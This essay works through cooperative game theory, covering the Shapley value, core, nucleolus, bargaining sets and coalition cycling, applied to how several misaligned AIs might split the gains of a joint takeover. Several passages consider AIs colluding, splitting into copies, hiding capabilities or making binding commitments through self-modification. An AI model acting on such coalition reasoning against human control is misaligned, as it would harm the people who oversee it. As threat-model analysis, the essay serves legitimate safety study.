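In a convex game, where returns to cooperation increase as the coalition grows, the Shapley value is always in the core, because it averages the stable divisions that the different joining orders produce. In the convex version of the three-AI game, with pairs worth 45, 40 and 35, the Shapley value is 42.5, 40 and 37.5, which gives every pair far more than it would get by leaving.

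The Shapley value can lie in the core even when a game is not convex. The original three-AI game with AB lowered to 80 is not convex, because A adds 80 to B but only 50 to B and C together. Yet its Shapley value, about 43.3 for A and 38.3 each for B and C, gives every pair at least what it could earn on its own. *The Shapley value and average convex games* (1993) defines two classes of games, both wider than the convex games, in which the value lies in the core. Abe and Nakada (2021) describe exactly which games have a Shapley value in the core: those that can be built by adding up non-negative multiples of certain simple games. So if two deals each have a stable Shapley value, the combined deal does too.

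If a takeover needs any k of n equally useful AIs, with k less than n, no division of the gains is stable, including the Shapley value, which gives each AI 1/n. In Hanson's pie, the Shapley value is the equal split, which is unstable.

### Why AIs might settle on it anyway

AIs have to agree on a rule for dividing gains, and every rule favors somebody. The Shapley value can resolve this disagreement, because AIs that accepted its four axioms and the same table of values would all compute the same shares. Small mistakes in the table also have only a small effect on those shares. For example, raising the value of AB from 90 to 96 empties the core but changes no AI's Shapley value by more than 2.

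Quite different fairness conditions also lead to the Shapley value. Serrano reports that in 1985 the economist Peyton Young replaced additivity and the null-player condition with the requirement that a player's share depend only on its own marginal contributions, and got the same division. Manea gives another route, called *balanced contributions*, which requires that for any two players, each lose the same amount if the other withdraws. In the three-AI game, A would lose 5 if B withdrew, since it would then split 80 equally with C, and B would lose 5 if A withdrew. The condition also holds for B and C, though each of them would *gain* 5 if the other withdrew.

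Some bargaining procedures also lead selfish players to the Shapley value. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) describes the best-known one. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. If anyone refuses, then with some probability the proposer drops out with nothing and the others continue without it. Otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random from the same group.

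Suppose a rejected proposer always drops out. If the others refuse A's proposal, B and C will bargain over 70 and can expect 35 each. So A offers them 35 each, which they accept, and keeps 50. If B proposes, it must offer A and C 40 each and keeps 40. If C proposes, it must offer A and B 45 each and keeps 30. A's average over the three cases is (50 + 40 + 45)/3 = 45, B's is 40 and C's is 35. The averages are the same when a rejected proposer drops out only some of the time. As the chance of dropping out approaches zero, each player's proposal approaches the Shapley value.

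Manea describes a second procedure, published by Faruk Gul in 1989. Players meet in random pairs, and one offers to buy everything the other owns. If the players are very patient and every meeting ends in a sale, their expected payoffs are again the Shapley value. But a player's payoff can depend heavily on luck. In the three-AI game, C's expected payoff is 45 if it takes part in the first sale and 15 if A and B meet first, which averages to 35 over the random first meetings.

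The value also has close relatives elsewhere in bargaining theory. With two players, it gives each its fallback plus half of what they gain by cooperating. With transferable utility, this is the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that makes the product of the players' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure also leads to Nash's solution when only unanimous agreement produces a gain, even if the players can't transfer utility. John Harsanyi proposed a more general solution in 1963 that connects the two, and a writer on AI alignment later rediscovered it while looking for a division so neutral that even aliens might arrive at it. (Harsanyi's version also takes threats into account, so an AI can raise its share by having a cheap way to hurt the others.)

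If people keep reaching the same result by different routes, AIs built by different companies might reach it too. I put only moderate weight on this, because the routes share assumptions.

 All of them treat the players symmetrically, and the bargaining procedures also restrict who may deal with whom.

In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, A and B can't leave together and take 90, because every proposal goes to all the remaining players. A and B can bargain as a pair only if C has dropped out. Perry and Reny's procedure has no such restriction. Any player may propose a deal to any coalition at any time, and the result is a core division.

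Smaller changes to the rules also change the result. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2014), in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values*, note that if a refusal puts one of the other players, rather than the proposer, at risk of dropping out, the average outcome is an equal split. They also show that shares become more equal when delay shrinks the gains, because a player who can hold everyone up by refusing gains power over the proposer. If each extra round shrinks the AIs' gains by 1 percent and a rejected proposer has a 1 percent chance of dropping out, the average shares are about 42.5, 40 and 37.5, halfway between the Shapley value and an equal split. A and B together would then get 7.5 less than they could by leaving.

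### Why a self-interested AI might refuse

Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify to a selfish agent. Serrano says it has less normative content than the others, and Manea calls it "difficult to motivate," since combining two games may lead to behavior that neither would produce alone.

Suppose A, B and C have two deals to settle. The first is the takeover worth 120, which needs A and either B or C. The second is a project worth 60, which needs both B and C but not A. If they settle the deals separately, the core gives A all 120 from the first, and B and C share the 60 from the second. If they settle them together, and anyone who walks out of one deal walks out of both, then 60 each is also stable. A can no longer lure B away with a small offer, because B would lose its project with C. So B and C would want to settle the deals together, while A would want to settle them separately. The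 Shapley value is 80, 50 and 50 either way, so it does not reflect this disagreement.

Manea offers a better motivation for a rescaled version of additivity. If the AIs don't yet know which of two games they will face, each should expect the same share on average whether they agree before or after finding out. That is a reasonable property for a rule, but an AI that expects to do better by waiting has no reason to care about it. Young's approach avoids additivity, but A might equally ask why its share should depend on what it would add to coalitions that will never form. Accepting additivity also doesn't commit anyone to the Shapley value in every setting. In a model where the players choose a joint action and can compensate one another, Curello and Jindani combine additivity with other conditions and arrive at a family of solutions.

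The axioms also take the list of players for granted. Suppose a factory owner and ten workers produce one unit per worker, and nothing without the owner. The owner's Shapley value is 5 and each worker's is 0.5. A worker might object that the factory also depends on the people who built it, the scientists behind its machines, and the parents whose money the owner inherited. If just one of these people, say an engineer, counts as a player whom the factory can't do without, the owner's share drops to about 3.3 and the engineer gets the same. But each worker's share also drops, from 0.5 to about 0.33, so the objection costs the worker who raised it. (An owner who could pass as two indispensable players would collect about 6.7 in total, which suggests that an AI might gain by splitting into copies.)

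The same thing can happen to the AIs. If a cloud company could shut down any coalition's hardware, adding it to the three-AI game as a fourth player would give it 50 and leave A, B and C with about 26.7, 23.3 and 20. One natural reply is that only those who can still withhold something count as players. This rules out the scientists and the parents, who have already made their contributions, but it would also rule out an AI that had already done its part of the takeover. It also makes the Shapley value a measure of leverage, which is hard to present as fair.

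Even if the AIs agree on the players and the axioms, A and B can get 5 more by leaving. Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what happens when players can form groups freely, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what they should get. That recommendation matters to agents that care about fairness, but the AIs in these scenarios care only about their own goals.

Before any of the AIs knew whether it would be in A's position or C's, they would have a reason to commit to some rule, so that nobody later walked out and reduced the total to 90. They might choose the Shapley value, but they would have no reason to prefer it to any other rule that divides the whole 120, because every such rule gives each AI 40 on average if it is equally likely to end up in each position. Once they knew their positions, A and B would want to renegotiate the Shapley division unless leaving meant a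 large enough loss. In the three-AI game, any loss above 5 units would keep the pair in. When A is indispensable and B and C are rivals, the loss would have to be more than 20.

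## The nucleolus and other nearly stable divisions

When the core is empty, every division leaves some group that could gain by leaving, but that gain may be large or small. A pair that could gain only a hundredth of a unit might not bother to leave. So one can look for a division that minimizes the largest gain any group could get by leaving.

### Excess and the least core

The *excess* of a coalition S under a division x is v(S) − x(S), the amount S could get alone minus the amount it gets under x. (Some authors use the opposite sign.) A coalition with a positive excess has a reason to leave, and a division is in the core when no coalition has a positive excess. The table gives the excess of each pair in the stronger-pair version under four divisions of the 120 units.

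| Division (A, B, C) | AB | AC | BC | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (40, 40, 40) | 16 | 0 | −10 | 16 |
| Shapley value (46, 41, 33) | 9 | 1 | −4 | 9 |
| C held to its core limit (54, 42, 24) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (52, 42, 26) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The excesses in every row add up to 6 because the three pairs are worth 246 in total, while their shares always add up to 240, since each AI belongs to two pairs. Changing the division can therefore shift the motive to leave from one pair to another but can't reduce the total. The largest excess is at least 2, and it equals 2 only if all three excesses do, which happens only at 52, 42 and 26. Each AI then gets 2 more than the most it could have in a core division.

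For any number ε, the *ε-core* is the set of divisions under which no coalition has an excess above ε. *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (Shapley and Shubik, 1966) introduced the idea. The *least core* is the ε-core for the smallest ε that makes it non-empty. In the stronger-pair version, that ε is 2 and the least core contains only the division above.

### The nucleolus

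The least core often contains more than one division, because minimizing the largest excess may not determine every share. Schmeidler (1969), in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, proposed narrowing these divisions to those that also make the second largest excess as small as possible, then the third, and so on until only one is left. That division is the *nucleolus*.

The convex version of the three-AI game, with pairs worth 45, 40 and 35, needs two steps. Every excess is negative there, so the procedure maximizes the loss of the coalition that would lose least by leaving. If C's share is c, then C alone has an excess of −c, and A and B together have an excess of c − 75. Raising c lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest at c = 37.5, where both are −37.5. That leaves 82.5 for A and B, and A could get anything from 40 to 45 without raising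 the largest excess. The second step sets B's share, b, by comparing the excess of B alone, −b, with that of A and C together, b − 80. The larger of these is smallest at b = 40, which leaves 42.5 for A. In this version the nucleolus and the Shapley value happen to be the same.

Every game that has an imputation has exactly one nucleolus. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) gives a short proof that there can't be two. Suppose two different divisions tied for best, with the same list of excesses from largest to smallest. If we average the two divisions, each coalition's excess is the average of its original two. Coalitions with the same excess under both divisions keep it, and the largest excess among the other coalitions falls. The average is therefore better than both divisions, so neither could be the nucleolus.

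The nucleolus is also in the core whenever the core isn't empty. A core division has no positive excess, and the nucleolus minimizes the largest excess, so it can't have a positive one either. In the original three-AI game, the nucleolus is therefore 50, 40 and 30. If AB is worth only 84, there are many stable divisions, and the nucleolus is 48, 38 and 34, which gives each AI 2 less than its limit. If a takeover needs A and either B or C, the nucleolus gives A everything, as the core does.

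### Reasons to accept it, and reasons not to

Selfish AIs might find the nucleolus acceptable because it balances the threats that any two of them can make against each other. In the stronger-pair version, it gives A, B and C 52, 42 and 26 units. If A deserts B, its best option is to join C, and together A and C would gain 2 units. If B deserts A, it can also join C, and together they would gain 2 units as well. The *kernel* is the set of divisions at which every two players' best threats against each other are equal. *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1977) describes the kernel as an equilibrium of many two-sided bargains. The nucleolus always belongs to the kernel.

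People seem to have reached the same rule long before game theory. A passage in the Talmud divides an estate among three creditors who claim 100, 200 and 300. An estate of 100 is split equally, and an estate of 300 gives each creditor half its claim. For an estate of 200, the shares are 50, 75 and 75, which scholars attributed to a copying error. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that all three divisions match the nucleolus of a game in which a group of creditors can secure whatever remains after the others collect their full claims. Under the Talmud's rule for two claimants, each concedes whatever it doesn't claim, and they split the rest equally. When the estate is 200, the first two creditors receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100, so it concedes 25 to the second, and they split the other 100, which gives them 50 and 75. The same rule reproduces the shares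 of the other two pairs.

The nucleolus depends on how one compares the complaints of large and small groups. An excess of 3 means more to a pair than to thirty AIs who would have to share it, so the *per-capita nucleolus* divides each excess by the size of the coalition. This makes no difference in the three-AI game, where all the groups with a motive to leave are pairs. In the earlier four-AI game, the leader with any one partner, or the other three together, could get ¾ of the total. There the nucleolus gives the leader 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, while the per-capita version gives them about 0.44 and 0.19. Only the leader would favor the per-capita version, so the AIs would have to bargain over how to measure complaints.

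A second difficulty with the nucleolus is that an AI can get less when one of its coalitions becomes more productive. Under the Shapley value, no member of a coalition gets less if that coalition's worth rises and nothing else changes. Iñarra and colleagues report Peyton Young's 1985 result that, with five or more players, no rule can guarantee this if it always picks a core division when there is one. An AI that expected the others to apply the nucleolus might therefore have a reason to hide what some coalition could do.

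The nucleolus also has less support from bargaining theory than the Shapley value does. According to Iñarra and colleagues, Serrano designed a procedure in 1993 to lead three selfish players to the nucleolus, and proved that the result can't be extended to more players in general. For larger groups, the known procedures cover special cases, such as bankruptcies.

### Measuring instability with a fine or a subsidy

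The least core also measures how unstable a game is. Suppose that any coalition that leaves loses a fixed amount. In the stronger-pair version, a loss of 2 units makes the division 52, 42 and 26 stable, and no smaller loss makes any division stable.

One could instead reward the players for staying together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the *cost of stability* as the smallest outside payment to the grand coalition, made only if everyone stays, that gives the game a non-empty core. In the stronger-pair version, the AIs have 120 units and would need 123, so the cost of stability is 3. Nobody may be willing to subsidize an alliance of misaligned AIs, but the core would also become non-empty if all three together could produce 3 more units that no smaller group could.

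The fine and the subsidy are closely related. With the subsidy, the stable division is 53, 43 and 27. Taking 1 unit back from each AI leaves shares of 52, 42 and 26, so each pair gets 2 units less than it could earn on its own, or 1 unit less per member. A departure cost of 1 unit per member would therefore remove any gain from leaving, just as a subsidy of 3 does. Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues (2025) prove in *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* that, for groups that share costs, the smallest sufficient subsidy equals the number of players times the smallest sufficient departure cost per member. The argument also applies to gains as long as taking the subsidy back leaves nobody with a negative share.

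In Hanson's pie, six agents hold 60 percent under an equal split, so they can gain 40 percent of the pie by shutting out the other four. No other division makes the largest such gain smaller, because groups of six hold 60 percent on average under any division, so at least one group holds 60 percent or less. An equal split is therefore stable if the penalty for breaking away is at least 40 percent of the pie for a group of six, or a fifteenth of a pie per member. Without a penalty, a subsidy would have to give each of the ten agents an extra fifteenth, or two thirds of a pie in total. Bachrach and colleagues' formula for equal voters gives the same total, 10/6 − 1.

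These numbers distinguish between games whose cores are all empty. If a takeover needs 99 of 100 AIs, a group of 99 gains 1 percent of the prize by excluding the last AI, compared with the 40 percent that six agents gain in Hanson's pie. In the film's treasure expedition, with five people and two needed per piece, an equal split is stable if leaving costs each person a tenth of a piece. With 101 people, a cost of about a two-hundredth of a piece each is enough, because only one person is left without a partner. Shapley and Shubik found the same effect of size in markets, where a market with enough traders has a stable outcome, in their looser sense, even if its core is empty.

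Large groups aren't always so close to stability. Bachrach and colleagues consider games in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. If the players are interchangeable, doubling the total gain is always enough to stabilize the grand coalition. If they aren't, the total may have to grow to almost √n times its original size, where n is the number of players. Their worst cases have many small winning groups that overlap. The smallest example has seven AIs and seven winning trios, with each AI in three trios and any two trios sharing exactly one AI. For the members of every trio to receive at least the whole prize between them, the payments to all seven AIs must total at least 7/3 of the prize, so a sponsor would have to add 4/3 of it. If any four of the seven could win but no three could, the sponsor would have to add 3/4 of the prize.

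The fine and the subsidy needn't rank games in the same order. Strass (2026), in lecture slides also titled *Cooperative Games*, gives two games that need the same subsidy but different fines. In the ten-player version of the first, any player could take the prize of 1 alone. In the ten-player version of the second, only two of the players could each take the prize of 9 alone. Both games need a subsidy of 9. The first needs a fine of only 0.9 on each departing group, because an equal split gives each player 0.1 and a player who left could get 1. The second needs a fine of 4.5, because the two players can get at most 4.5 each if they split the prize equally, and either could get 9 by leaving. Whether an alliance looks fragile can thus depend on whether its members can penalize departures or only reward staying.

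### Objections that someone can answer

The *bargaining set* is another response to an empty core. It depends on whether a complaint would survive a reply, rather than on how large the complaint is. *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games* (Aumann and Maschler, 1964) developed the idea, and other versions followed.

An *objection* of one player against another is a plan to form a coalition without the second player, in which the first gets more than under the original division and no other member gets less. A *counter-objection* is a plan by the second player to form a coalition without the first. It must give anyone who belongs to both coalitions at least as much as they would get under the objection, and its other members at least as much as they get under the original division. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection to it has a counter-objection.

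In the three-player majority game, any two players can together take a prize of 1. Suppose each player has a third, and A objects against C by offering B half and keeping half. C can offer B the same half and keep the other half, which is more than its third. Any objection must give A more than a third, which leaves B less than two thirds, so C can match B's share and still keep more than a third. The equal split is therefore in the bargaining set, although every pair blocks it.

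An unequal split of the whole prize isn't stable in this sense. If A has 0.5, B has 0.3 and C has 0.2, C can object against A by offering B 0.6 and keeping 0.4. A can't match that offer and keep its own 0.5. The same reasoning applies whenever one player has more than another, because the player with less can outbid the player with more for the third.

The reasoning also works if only A and B join forces, with half each and nothing for C. If A threatens to switch to C to get more than half, B can make C the same offer and also get more than half. Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 4* explains that an objection in this setting is meant to extract a payment from a partner, not to change the coalition.

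In the stronger-pair version, the only division of the 120 units in the bargaining set is again 52, 42 and 26. A and B could leave with 53 and 43, but C could answer by offering B 43 and keeping 27 of the 70 that B and C can get. At the Shapley value of 46, 41 and 33, A could offer B 49 and keep 47. C has no answer to this, because it would need 82 units to match B's 49 and keep its own 33, and B and C can get only 70.

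The bargaining set is less precise in Hanson's pie. Suppose the pie is split equally, and one of the ten agents recruits five others to take everything and leave four with nothing. Any of the four can respond by proposing a coalition of all four and the two recruits who were offered least. The four would keep a tenth each, and the two recruits would get what they were already offered. The five recruits were offered less than 0.9 in total, so those two were offered less than 0.36, and the response needs less than 0.76 of the pie. Because so much is left over, the response would still work if the original shares were slightly unequal, so many other divisions are in the bargaining set too.

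Iñarra and colleagues note that the nucleolus is in the kernel and the kernel is in the bargaining set, so neither set is empty in a game that has an imputation. The bargaining set also contains the core, since a core division faces no objections.

### The motive to leave remains

The bargaining set treats an objection as harmless if someone can answer it, but this assumes the answer comes in time. If A and B can sign a binding agreement at 53 and 43 before C makes its offer, C's counter-objection has no effect. Even if C answers in time, the definition gives no reason for the bidding to stop there. A could make B a better offer, and C could try to match that too.

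More fundamentally, the nucleolus does not remove the incentive to leave when the core is empty. At 52, 42 and 26, each pair can still gain 2 by leaving. Every other division would give some pair more to gain, but that gives an AI that cares only about its own total no reason to forgo its part of the 2 units. C might also dispute the choice of division, since the Shapley value would give it 33. Only one pair can leave, and the AI left behind gets zero, so each AI has a reason to make a deal with one of the others before those two make a deal without it.

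## Why coalitions cycle, and what makes them stop

A deal between two AIs may not last if either can still drop it for a better one. The simplest case has three agents, A, B and C, who divide 100 units by majority vote, so any two can take everything. In the discussion under *Timeless Decision Theory*, a commenter used this case to simplify Hanson's example of ten agents dividing a pie, and listed a series of proposals, each of which two agents prefer to the one before.

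| Proposer | A, B, C receive | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 0 | (starting point) |
| C | 0, 55, 45 | B gains 5, C gains 45 |
| A | 50, 0, 50 | A gains 50, C gains 5 |
| B | 55, 45, 0 | A gains 5, B gains 45 |
| C | 0, 55, 45 | B gains 10, C gains 45 |

Each new division can pass because two agents gain from it and two votes are enough. C's second proposal is the same as its first, so the agents can cycle through the same three deals forever.

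Each division in the sequence dominates the one before it, because a pair can enforce it and both members gain. But dominance is not *transitive*, which means that X can dominate Y, and Y can dominate Z, without X dominating Z. Here 50-0-50 dominates 0-55-45, which dominates 50-50-0. But 50-0-50 does not dominate 50-50-0, because A gets 50 either way and only C gains. A different pair carries out each step, and the agent who loses cannot block it, so a series of steps that each benefit the pair making them can lead back to the original division.

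Another commenter suspected a link to Condorcet's paradox, and there is one. The 18th-century mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if every voter has a consistent ranking. The three deals in the cycle have exactly this pattern:

- A prefers 55-45-0 to 50-0-50, and 50-0-50 to 0-55-45.
- B prefers 0-55-45 to 55-45-0, and 55-45-0 to 50-0-50.
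- C prefers 50-0-50 to 0-55-45, and 0-55-45 to 55-45-0.

In an ordinary election, the paradox depends on how the voters rank the candidates, and often one candidate beats all the others. But when three selfish agents divide a fixed sum, no division can beat all the others, because some agent always has a positive share and the other two can vote to take it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that Hanson's story makes most of the agents passive. The four outsiders accept an eighth each, when they could approach other members of the majority and ask for more. That is a fair criticism of the story, but all three agents make proposals in the sequence above, and it still cycles. The same commenter pointed out that the story lets the agents bargain forever without losing anything. This objection matters more because most things that could stop a cycle either penalize further bargaining or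 end it.

### When the core is not empty

In 1996, A. Sengupta and K. Sengupta proved that if a game has a non-empty core, then from any imputation outside it, some finite chain of blocking moves leads to a stable division in the core. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2012) show in *An optimal bound to access the core in TU-games* that n players never need more than n − 1 moves, so nine are enough for ten agents.

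These theorems count a move as blocking if at least one member of the coalition gains and none loses, whereas the definition used so far requires every member to gain. The difference matters in the three-AI game. From an equal split of 40 each, A and B can leave with 90, with A taking 50 and B keeping 40. Because B gains nothing, this move counts as blocking only under the theorems' definition. If C then takes 30, the AIs reach 50, 40 and 30, the only division in the core.

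If every member of a coalition insists on some gain, however small, the AIs never reach the core from an equal split. As long as B has at least 40 and C at least 30, they have no motive to leave together, so A takes part in every move. A's partner must gain each time, and the AI left out still has at least its core share. B and C therefore always hold more than 70 between them, and A always gets less than 50. Béal and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with any larger number of players. The failure has little practical importance here, because A and B could still move straight to 49.98, 40.01 and 30.01, which is very close to the core.

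In these chains, the players always have the full gain to divide, even after a coalition objects. Kóczy and Lauwers (2002) let coalitions break up in *The Coalition Structure Core is Accessible*. A coalition that leaves gets only its own value, the partners it abandons may fall back to what each can get alone, and everyone else keeps their existing deal. They prove that a finite chain of moves still leads to a stable outcome whenever one exists.

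For example, suppose that in the three-AI game A and B have formed a pair, in which A gets 60 and B gets 30, while C has nothing. All three can then join and divide the 120, with 60 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. B and C now hold 60 together but could get 70 as a pair, so they leave with 40 and 30, and A falls to 0. When A rejoins them, the three produce 50 more units and A takes all 50, which brings them to the core in three moves. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2011) prove in *On the number of blocks required to access the coalition structure core* that chains of this kind need at most (n² + 4n)/4 moves, or 35 for ten agents.

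These results show only that agents *can* reach the core. Kóczy and Lauwers give a game in which each pair can get 2 and all three players together can get 6, so an equal split of 2 each is stable. Yet the players can still cycle through the splits 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1, because the outsider can always offer one member of the current pair the same share it already has. With slightly unequal shares, like those in the table above, both members of each new pair would gain. The cycle lasts only if nobody proposes an agreement among all three, which could double the share of both players in the current pair. Capable AIs seem unlikely to overlook such an agreement for long.

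Stronger results exist for particular bargaining processes. Kóczy and Lauwers credit J. R. Green (1974) with a process that reaches the core with probability one, and L. S.-Y. Wu (1977) with one that converges to it. But Bhattacharya and Abderrahmane show in *The Core as the Set of Eventually Stable Outcomes* (2006) that Sengupta and Sengupta's theorem can fail when players cannot transfer gains one for one. So if the AIs are dividing territory or influence, a stable division may exist that no chain of blocking moves reaches.

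### When the core is empty

Juan Carlos Cesco proved a converse result, which *Approximated Cycles in TU-Games* (Cesco, 2015) restates. He considers moves in which a coalition with a positive excess takes exactly that amount from the outsiders. Its members split the gain equally, and the outsiders split the loss equally. A game has an empty core if and only if some sequence of these moves returns to the division it started from.

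The cycle in Kóczy and Lauwers's game does not contradict this, because the players there give up part of the total by forming pairs. In Cesco's cycles, the players always divide the full v(N). His theorem guarantees that at least one such cycle exists when the core is empty, but not that the players will enter it. Some divisions in the cycle may also give a player less than it could get alone.

*U-transfer schemes and dynamical systems in n-person TU-games* (Cesco and Calí, 2004) shows what will happen in a three-player game if the coalition with the largest excess always moves next. If the core is empty and larger coalitions are never worth less than smaller ones, every imputation leads toward one of two three-step cycles. The table applies the largest-excess rule to both versions of the running example. The AI left out of each move accepts a smaller share instead of leaving, so the total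 stays at 120.

| Move | Three-AI game | Stronger-pair version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 |
| 1 | A and B: 45, 45, 30 | A and B: 48, 48, 24 |
| 2 | A and C: 47.5, 40, 32.5 | A and C: 52, 40, 28 |
| 3 | A and B: 48.75, 41.25, 30 | A and B: 54, 42, 24 |
| 4 | A and C: 49.4, 40, 30.6 | B and C: 50, 44, 26 |
| 5 | A and B: 49.7, 40.3, 30 | A and C: 52, 40, 28 |

In the original game, the shares approach the core division of 50, 40 and 30. In the stronger-pair version, the AIs enter a cycle at the second move and return to the same division at the fifth. Nobody's share varies by more than 4 units, about 3 percent of the gains, and the three divisions average 52, 42 and 26, which is the nucleolus. The majority game also has an empty core, but it is much less stable. The same rule leads to cycles in which each agent's share swings between nothing and two thirds of the prize.

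Less is certain for games with more than three players. As of 2015, Cesco had proved that every game with an empty core has approximate cycles under the rule that the most aggrieved coalition moves, but he could not prove that every such game has an exact cycle.

Without a rule about who moves next, it is much harder to predict where the players will end up. Herings and Kóczy (2020), in *The Equivalence of the Minimal Dominant Set and the Myopic Stable Set*, look for the smallest set of outcomes that players can always reach by blocking and can't leave once inside. Every game has exactly one such set, and if the game has stable outcomes, the set consists of those. In the three-player majority game, it contains every division in which two players share the whole prize and the third is on its own. Players can get from any of these divisions to any other through a series of moves. So if we know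 only that players can block, we can predict that one player will be left out at any given time, but not which one or how the other two will share.

### Foresight and conventions

Agents that looked more than one step ahead might not enter the cycle. Suppose C offers B 55 in place of 50. If B accepts, A is left with nothing and could then offer C an even split. C would gain by accepting, and B would end up with 0. If B expects this, it should turn down the 55.

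John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized this reasoning in 1944 with the *stable set*, a set of divisions that do not dominate one another and together dominate every other division. In the majority game, the three equal two-way splits, 50-50-0, 50-0-50 and 0-50-50, form a stable set. None dominates another, because moving from one to another benefits only one agent. Under any other division of the 100 units, at least two agents have less than 50, and two such agents can both gain by splitting the units equally between themselves.

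A stable set works like a convention. If everyone expects the bargaining to end at an equal two-way split, an agent that accepts an offer of 55 loses by it, because the other two then split the gains equally and leave it out. The convention doesn't determine which pair will form, and it requires agents not to switch partners when they are indifferent. Under 50-50-0, C can offer A the same 50 it already has, and the arrangement fails if A accepts.

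The same game has other stable sets, some of which treat the agents very unequally. Suppose that by convention C always gets 10, while A and B may split the remaining 90 in any way. These divisions don't dominate one another, because whatever A gains, B loses. If C has more than 10, A and B can both gain by cutting C back to 10. If C has less than 10, it can join whichever of A and B has less, take 10 for itself and give that agent up to 90. So this convention is just as stable as the equal splits, and a similar one exists for any fixed amount below 50. AIs with great foresight would still have to agree on a convention, though they would be better at following one.

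Stable sets may also not describe foresight well, because their definition compares divisions only one move at a time. Béal and colleagues note that John Harsanyi proposed judging a move by the whole chain of blocks it could start. Polanski and Vega-Redondo write in *Coalition bargaining in repeated games* that Michael Chwe in 1994 and Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra in 2015 modified the stable set to account for farsighted behavior.

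### Rules for making proposals

Parliaments divide budgets by majority vote without cycling forever. In 1989, the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn explained this with a model of bargaining under fixed rules, which Squintani summarizes in *Models of Elections*. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and all the members vote on it. If a majority accepts, the bargaining ends. If not, another round begins with a new randomly chosen proposer, and the delay makes the prize worth less to everyone. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a unit received one round later is worth 0.9 units now.

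With three identical agents and 100 units to divide, each agent expects an average of 33.3 units from a new round. Waiting a round reduces the value of that to 0.9 × 33.3 = 30. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers one agent 30, gives the other nothing, and keeps 70. The partner accepts because it can't expect more by refusing. The first proposal passes, so there is no cycle, even though the game's core is empty.

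In general, with an odd number n of agents and a discount factor of δ, the proposer keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n) of the prize. With 101 agents and the same discount factor, the proposer would keep about 55 units, and each of its fifty partners would get less than one.

The commenter who objected to free and unlimited time suspected that ten agents would settle on an equal split if bargaining had a cost. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, delay does have a cost and the agents have equal *expected* shares, but they agree on a 70-30-0 division.

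The cycle stops because an accepted proposal is final and the excluded agent can't make a counteroffer before the vote. Impatience affects only how much the proposer must offer its partner, so AIs that bargain very quickly would stop too. Suppose a round takes one second and the prize loses a tenth of its value per day. The discount factor per round is then above 0.99999, so waiting another round barely reduces the prize. The proposer still offers one agent about 33.3 and keeps 66.7, and the first proposal still passes.

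If agreements are not final, however, control can keep changing hands even when every agent looks ahead. The survey *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (2022) covers models in which the members bargain again every period and the last agreement stays in force until they replace it. One possible result is a "rotating dictator" equilibrium, in which each period's proposer takes everything. Suppose A currently has the whole prize and B is picked at random to propose next. C gets nothing this period whether it accepts or refuses B's proposal, and its chance of becoming the proposer later is the same either way, so it has no reason to vote against B.

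Baron and Ferejohn's prediction assumes that agents ignore what happened in earlier rounds. The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011) report that without this assumption, any division can be an equilibrium if there are at least five members and they are patient enough. For five members, a discount factor above 0.875 is enough. The notes call this result unsatisfactory, partly because it requires members to know the complete history, which newly elected legislators might not. AIs with full records of their negotiations would know it, and AIs that negotiate quickly would be patient between rounds, so the model predicts less about them than about a parliament.

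The outcome also depends on the details of the rules. Britz and Gersbach, in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, find that when members can amend a proposal before the final vote, delays are longer and divisions less equal than Baron and Ferejohn predicted. Once the rules are fixed, though, theory can make precise predictions. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), which applies this kind of bargaining to agreements among countries, cites a 2013 proof by Hülya Eraslan and Andrew McLennan that payoffs are unique in any simple game if behavior doesn't depend on history.

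AIs dividing the proceeds of a takeover would have no existing rules like a parliament's. They could draw lots for the right to propose a division, but an AI about to get nothing would then have a strong reason to make an offer outside that procedure.

### Binding deals, deadlines and the cost of switching

If two agents can bind themselves permanently, the first deal they sign ends the cycle. Some AIs might be able to do this without courts. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that an agent could make a trait permanent by rewriting its own code so that the new code provably never changes that trait. The other AI would also need to check the new code, which may or may not be possible. If it is, binding deals would stop the cycle more reliably for AIs than for people.

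Binding deals would end the cycle. The first two agents to commit would get 50 each and the third would get 0, although all three are in identical positions. If A and C could commit within milliseconds and seemed likely to sign without B, B would be better off signing for 40 than waiting. The result could therefore depend on who asks first, which the commenter who listed the cycle thought unrealistic.

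If a deadline outside the agents' control stops the bargaining at a random moment, each agent can expect roughly its average share over the cycle, which is 35 for A, 33.3 for B and 31.7 for C. The same commenter argued that an equal three-way split would then be hard to upset, since nobody could expect to do much better by restarting the cycle. Agents that dislike risk would have a further reason to accept the split, because it rules out ending up with nothing. The argument fails if the agents know when the deadline is. Each would then try to have its own deal in place at the last moment, and faster agents could make more offers before then.

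Agents may also lose some units when they switch partners. Under an equal three-way split, any two agents hold 66.7 of the 100 units they could take together, so they gain nothing by leaving out the third if switching loses them 16.7 units each. Under a 50-50-0 split, C and either of the others hold only 50 units between them, so the loss must be at least 25 units each to remove the gain from switching. If the loss is between 16.7 and 25 units each, the three-way split is stable and the two-way split is not.

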